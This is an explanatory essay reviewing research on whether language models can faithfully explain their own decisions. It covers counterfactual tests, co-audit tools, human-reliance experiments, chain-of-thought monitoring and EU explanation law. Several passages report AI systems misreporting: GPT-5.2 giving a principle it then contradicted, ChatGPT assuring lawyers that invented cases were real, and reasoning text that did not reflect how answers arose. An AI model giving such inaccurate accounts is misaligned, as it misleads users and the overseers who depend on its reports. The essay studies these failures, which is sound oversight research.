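Suppose the predictors guess a bank chatbot's decision correctly for 80 of 100 altered applications, and for 86 after reading its explanations. The explanations have removed a net 6 of 20 errors, so NSG is 30 per cent. If accuracy had fallen to 78 per cent, NSG would be −10 per cent.

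The gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent across the 18 models. It averaged 6 per cent for moral dilemmas and 43 per cent for diabetes. The models sometimes wrote the explanation before the answer, so some explanations may have shaped the decision they were supposed to describe.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0 to 33.2 per cent for the Gemma 3 models. In the other three families, the gain was also larger with the models' own explanations. Mayne and colleagues take this consistent advantage as evidence of privileged access. But about nine-tenths of the gain remained when a model from another family wrote the explanation, so most of it did not depend on self-knowledge.

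Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the second case wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although its explanation implied that it would continue again.

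### Asking a model what would have changed its answer

The applicant might ask the chatbot a more precise question, such as how much less debt she would have needed. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models on questions like this. They recorded each model's decisions on small datasets containing every combination of values for two to four features, such as age and education, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse each decision.

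When simply asked for a change that would reverse the decision, the models usually gave one that worked but was far too large. To push a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset (10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors) 46 per cent of the time. When asked for the smallest change, the models usually proposed one too small to work. On the income data, the average success rate fell from 97 to 36 per cent. No model found the smallest change in more than 32 per cent of cases on any dataset.

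Random variation in the decisions doesn't explain these failures. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91 per cent of its failed proposals failed under every wording. If the bank's chatbot gave advice of this quality, it might tell the applicant to clear all her debts, or to pay off too little to reverse the refusal.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to edit film reviews and short statements just enough to reverse their own classifications. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. When the researchers told the models to name the key evidence before editing, the explanations became more plausible, in that the edits agreed more with people's reasons, but less faithful, in that they reversed the decision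 less often.

This improvement doesn't overturn the 2025 result. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how closely the edits resembled the original text, but they couldn't know the smallest edit that would have worked. Film reviews are also an easy case, since changing "terrible" to "great" would probably reverse almost any model's answer. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne and colleagues found no clear benefit from size among the GPT, Claude and Gemini models.

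### Which meaning of "cannot" survives

Sarkar's title, *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, is too strong if "cannot" means impossible in principle. Activations from an earlier answer can affect a later report, and trained models can describe some of their own computations. His argument is stronger for training data, because neither the conversation nor the cached activations record which documents shaped the parameters. A chatbot may correctly say where it learned something, but it can't look up the source in either one.

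The evidence supports Sarkar if "cannot" means that models don't reliably report how they reached an answer. Their explanations contain real information about what the models will do, but the explanations are sometimes badly misleading and often fail when the user needs an exact answer.

Sarkar is also right that an ordinary self-explanation isn't a trace of the mechanism, and Kalyvas and colleagues warn against treating even successful edits as "direct access" to a model's reasoning. But LIME's formula isn't a trace of the mechanism either, so if Sarkar required one, he would have to remove LIME from his list of mechanismal explanations. If he instead accepts a tested connection to the model's behaviour, some self-explanations qualify, and the bank would have to find out which ones by changing the applicant's file and running the model again.

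## What people overseeing AI can rely on instead

In 2023, a New York court sanctioned lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Sarkar points to the less well-known fact that the lawyers had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT. It replied that one "is a real case" and that the others were in reputable databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis. Their firm later said it had failed to believe that a piece of technology could make up cases.

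Sarkar names three harms that exoplanations can do. They can give people false confidence in invented statements. People may also accept an exoplanation instead of examining the evidence for an answer. And when people discover that exoplanations don't explain the model, they may lose trust in AI systems generally. He therefore argues that presenting an exoplanation as an explanation to someone who expects a real one is a dark pattern, meaning an interface design that tricks its users.

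The lawyers, however, had asked whether the cases existed, not how ChatGPT produced the citations. Their question was more like the loan officer's than the applicant's. An honest account of the mechanism would have helped somewhat, because they would have learned that ChatGPT had composed the citations without looking anything up. But they could have found out whether the cases existed by searching Westlaw, without any such account.

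### Supporting the decision

Sarkar's alternative is to support the user's decision. People mostly want to know whether an output is correct, whether they can trust it and how to fix it if it is wrong. Tools that help them check AI-generated content are called co-audit tools. In *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) mention two principles for designing them: grounding the output in sources, and not letting the language model audit itself, as the lawyers did.

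One technique is to have a separate, deterministic program describe the AI's output. These descriptions are called "grounded utterances". Suppose a chatbot writes the formula =AVERAGE(B2:B40) for a column that runs to row 60. A program that translates formulas literally would print "the average of cells B2 to B40", and the user could notice the missing rows. The chatbot might instead describe the formula the user asked for, not the one it wrote.

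Another technique is to cite web pages that the user can open, as Microsoft Copilot does. Sarkar calls grounded utterances and citations "true explanations" because they rely on mechanisms and authorities outside the model that have a privileged view of how the output arose. But a web page contains no information about how a model wrote a sentence. The model may have produced the answer from its parameters and attached a page that happens to agree. Even if the system retrieved the page first, the link doesn't show that the page affected the answer. A citation helps people check an answer but doesn't explain how it arose, and the same is true of the translated formula.

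A citation can also hide how much the model has added. Sarkar and colleagues asked four commercial systems for the second-quarter revenue of Acme, a fictional company whose report put "total revenue" at $847.2 million. One system gave the exact figure, one quoted it with the surrounding words and one rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth wrote that "revenue" was $847.2 million, which assumes that the user meant total revenue. The report supports all four answers, but a reader of the last one must also check that assumption. If the user asks whether Acme is doing well, the system must also decide what counts as doing well, which the report can't settle.

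Sarkar and colleagues would label each statement by its relation to the source, for example as a quotation, a paraphrase, a deduction or an inference that needs an extra assumption. They have not yet built or tested these labels. They admit that almost any inference arguably needs an unstated assumption, so the last label could easily cover too much.

In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) also judge explanations by what people can do with them. They ask how knowing what activates neuron 2142 would help a student using ChatGPT for homework. They suggest instead showing users how other people have responded to the system's advice. In their example, a salesman follows an AI tool's suggested price and loses the client. The tool had listed the factors behind its price, but knowing that over 65 per cent of his colleagues had rejected its suggestions would have helped him more. This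 approach works only if the colleagues have knowledge the tool lacks. If they accept its prices uncritically, the record of their responses will reinforce its mistakes.

Sarkar proposes a disclaimer for users who ask a chatbot to explain itself. The chatbot would say that it is "incapable of explaining" its own behaviour, then give arguments for and against its previous answer and add that these don't explain why it gave that answer. "Incapable" is too strong, given the evidence that models have some access to their earlier activations. The disclaimer also might not have helped the lawyers, because they never asked for an explanation.

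### What helps people rely on AI appropriately

Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI system's answers when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 Americans eight difficult questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional AI model called Theta answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. The researchers prepared the responses in advance, with or without an explanation and with or without three links to sources.

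Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested something close to the second half of Sarkar's disclaimer. They asked 125 high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most of the participants couldn't solve the problems themselves, and half of the answers were wrong. Each of five groups of 25 saw the answers in a different form, one of which included arguments for and against each answer.

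The table shows what percentage of the AI's answers people accepted in each study.

| Study | What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Answer only | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| | With explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| | With sources | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| | With both | 79.9 | 76.9 |
| Palod and colleagues | Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| | With argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 |
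| | With arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 |
| | With reasoning text | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| | With summary of reasoning text | 66.0 | 51.0 |

In the study by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, while sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. People gave the correct answer 44.5 per cent of the time with Theta's answer alone, 47.7 per cent with an explanation, 52.6 per cent with sources and 51.5 per cent with both. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

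People opened a source in only 22 to 28 per cent of cases, so many must have judged the answer by whether it had links, which is risky when the links are bad. The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes earlier findings that citations can raise trust even when they only weakly support the answer.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers revealed the error by contradicting themselves. For example, one of Theta's responses included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. People relied less on these explanations, which supports Sarkar's view that AI explanations can aid critical thinking even if they reveal nothing about the model.

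People may use evidence more when they don't have to follow a link. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI system's verdicts on factual claims or do more research. Participants could open two evidence documents in the same window. They overwhelmingly named these documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. But they used them less when they also had a written explanation. Participants who trusted the system more tended to use the explanations more.

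The evidence for showing people arguments on both sides is promising but weak. People who saw both arguments accepted 46.9 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 54.2 per cent for people who saw only the answer. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the difference is about seven judgements and could easily be due to chance. Palod and colleagues conclude that only this format really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but people who saw the model's reasoning text judged just as many answers correctly (60.4 per cent).

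Participants also rated how well each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found the one-sided arguments helpful 83 per cent of the time, compared with 56.5 per cent for the original model's reasoning text, even though a different model had written the arguments afterwards.

A search found no test of Sarkar's own disclaimer, and no title in his list of work, *Publications & related shenanigans* (updated September 2026), indicates one. The nearest test is of a general warning to verify the AI's answers, in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024). In that study, 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. Some saw the advice with the warning, some with uncertain words highlighted, some with hints in place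 of a direct answer and some with no change.

All three changes made people less likely to follow bad advice, but generally less likely to follow good advice too. Only the warning improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. Sarkar's disclaimer might do better because it appears when someone asks for an explanation and gives them arguments to consider. But it might do worse if people skip the warning and read only the arguments that favour the answer.

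### Arguments to weigh and reasons to act on

In an opinion paper, *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) accept Sarkar's doubt that models can access the process behind their answers. They add that models tend to agree with or flatter their users. They propose treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate. A medical model, for instance, would present the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor.

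Yet Herrewijnen and colleagues also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". Taken literally, this rules out acting on the exoplanations that Sarkar recommends for critical thinking. It also fits poorly with their own medical example. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia and gives a shadow on an X-ray as the reason. The doctor can check the X-ray to judge whether the shadow supports the diagnosis. If it does, the argument is good even if the model based its answer on the patient's age.

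Their warning is right when the action depends on what the model did, as when the loan applicant decides whether to pay off her debts or a developer tries to correct an error. Sarkar's disclaimer allows for this difference by presenting the model's statements as arguments about the answer, not as an explanation of how the model reached it.

Herrewijnen and colleagues want developers to aim for self-explanations that are both faithful and useful for action, while Sarkar doubts that faithful ones are possible. Herrewijnen and colleagues also suggest an approach that avoids this dispute, in which a separate method such as LIME could produce the explanation and a language model could put it into plain language. Someone would then have to check that the language model hadn't added or omitted a cause.

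Weighing arguments also takes knowledge that many users don't have. Ehsan and Riedl had ChatGPT summarise one of their own papers. The summary gave the paper's framework three dimensions instead of two, and one of the researchers almost missed the mistake. A patient reading arguments for and against a diagnosis would find a similar error much harder to notice.

### Reading a model's chain of thought

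Developers who oversee a model can also read its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its final answer. The model generates its answer partly from this text, so the chain of thought can influence the answer, whereas an explanation written afterward can't. If a bank's chatbot writes "her debts exceed half her income" and then refuses the loan, the statement about her debts may have made the refusal more likely. The chain of thought is therefore not simply an exoplanation, because it is part of the process that produced the answer.

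A model's reasoning text can still be a poor account of how it reached its answer. The model may reach the answer through computations that never appear in the text, then write reasons that had no effect on it. Palod and colleagues cite experiments in which the correctness of the reasoning text was only loosely connected to the correctness of the answer. Other studies they cite found that models can reach correct answers with reasoning text that has no clear meaning, and that models don't always follow the reasoning they write.

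A developer can test whether a step in a model's chain of thought mattered by deleting or changing it, letting the model continue, and seeing whether the answer changes. Without a test like this, a chain of thought can give developers reason to suspect a problem but can't rule one out. If a chatbot writes that it will refuse an applicant because of her postcode, the developer should investigate, even if the rest of the reasoning is incomplete. If it mentions only her debts, her postcode may still have influenced the decision.

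Reasoning text can also persuade people when it shouldn't. In an experiment reported in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants knew they had a crucial piece of information that the AI lacked. They agreed with it 77.3 per cent of the time without its reasoning, 81.3 per cent with brief reasoning and 81.7 per cent with extensive reasoning. Developers looking for faults may be harder to persuade than these participants. Developers can also read the full text, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary, according to Palod and colleagues.

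### Legal rights to an explanation

The loan applicant can't read the chatbot's chain of thought or run the bank's model herself, so she depends on what the law requires the bank to tell her. Tech Policy Press describes the relevant rules in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and AI Act as ways to keep automated decisions fair.

Recital 71 of the GDPR mentions a right to an explanation of an automated decision, but a recital helps courts interpret a law and doesn't create a right by itself. In 2022, Sarkar called Recital 71 a bold statement of principle but also "weak and underspecified". He considered a French law slightly stronger because it specifies what an explanation must contain, such as the data used and its source. He also cited legal scholars who object that such rights leave it to individuals to challenge bad decisions, and that even accurate disclosure of a model's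 data and weights may not reveal bias.

The EU court's 2025 ruling on the Austrian phone contract, case C-203/22, answers part of this criticism. Citing the binding Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, the court held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A letter citing the applicant's debts would not meet this requirement if the bank's model had relied on her postcode. If a company objects that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. But the applicant still has to ask for the explanation and challenge the decision herself.

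The ruling doesn't require the kind of explanation that Sarkar considers out of reach. The court suggested describing a change that would have led to a different result, and a bank can find one by rerunning its model on altered files. It shouldn't ask a chatbot to guess, because models were bad at predicting which changes would alter their own decisions.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers many high-risk uses, including credit scoring, and applies even when a person makes the final decision based on the system's output. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, so an applicant would need to check the current text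 before relying on Article 86.

Even a true explanation can leave someone no better off. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has too many assets and owns a suitable home, and either fact is enough for a refusal. Google's Gemma-4-12B, given the rules and the application, explains that the family's assets are over the limit. This is true, but if the family reduces its assets and reapplies, the agency will refuse it because of the home.

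A refusal may have several independent reasons, each a set of facts that is sufficient by itself. The applicant can reverse the decision by changing facts cited in the explanation if and only if every reason includes at least one cited fact that the applicant may change without asking for something different. In the housing case, one reason includes the family's assets and another includes its home. The assets are the only cited fact that the family may change in this way, and they are not part of the second reason, so the explanation fails.

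Arunkumar V tested 141,750 explanations by 20 language models on seven sets of rules for US benefits and access to computer systems. When a refusal had several reasons, the five frontier models cited enough facts that changing them could reverse the refusal in 92 to 99 per cent of cases. Models with 8 to 21 billion parameters did so in only 23 to 70 per cent. When there were four or more independent reasons, the frontier models' average fell to 84 per cent.

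Gemma-4-31B fell from 97 to 58 per cent when it saw the request and the decision but not the rules. This fits Sarkar's argument that explaining a decision requires access to the facts behind it, although these models were explaining a separate system's decisions rather than their own.

Three language models judged whether the reasons given in the explanations were true. They rated 84 to 89 per cent of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness, and these ratings barely separated the explanations that could help from those that couldn't. When the judges rated whether acting on the explanation would work, the ratings from one of them, GPT-6 Luna, separated the two groups almost perfectly.

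Asking for every rule behind the refusal raised scores by 14 to 61 percentage points for all 14 open models that had scored below 90 per cent. Arunkumar V asked three smaller models what the person should change, and applying their advice exactly as written reversed the refusal only 17 to 21 per cent of the time.

Arunkumar V recommends building such explanations from the decision rules and testing whether acting on them works. An agency with written rules can list every reason for a refusal, but a bank that uses a neural network can't, so it would have to rely on testing.
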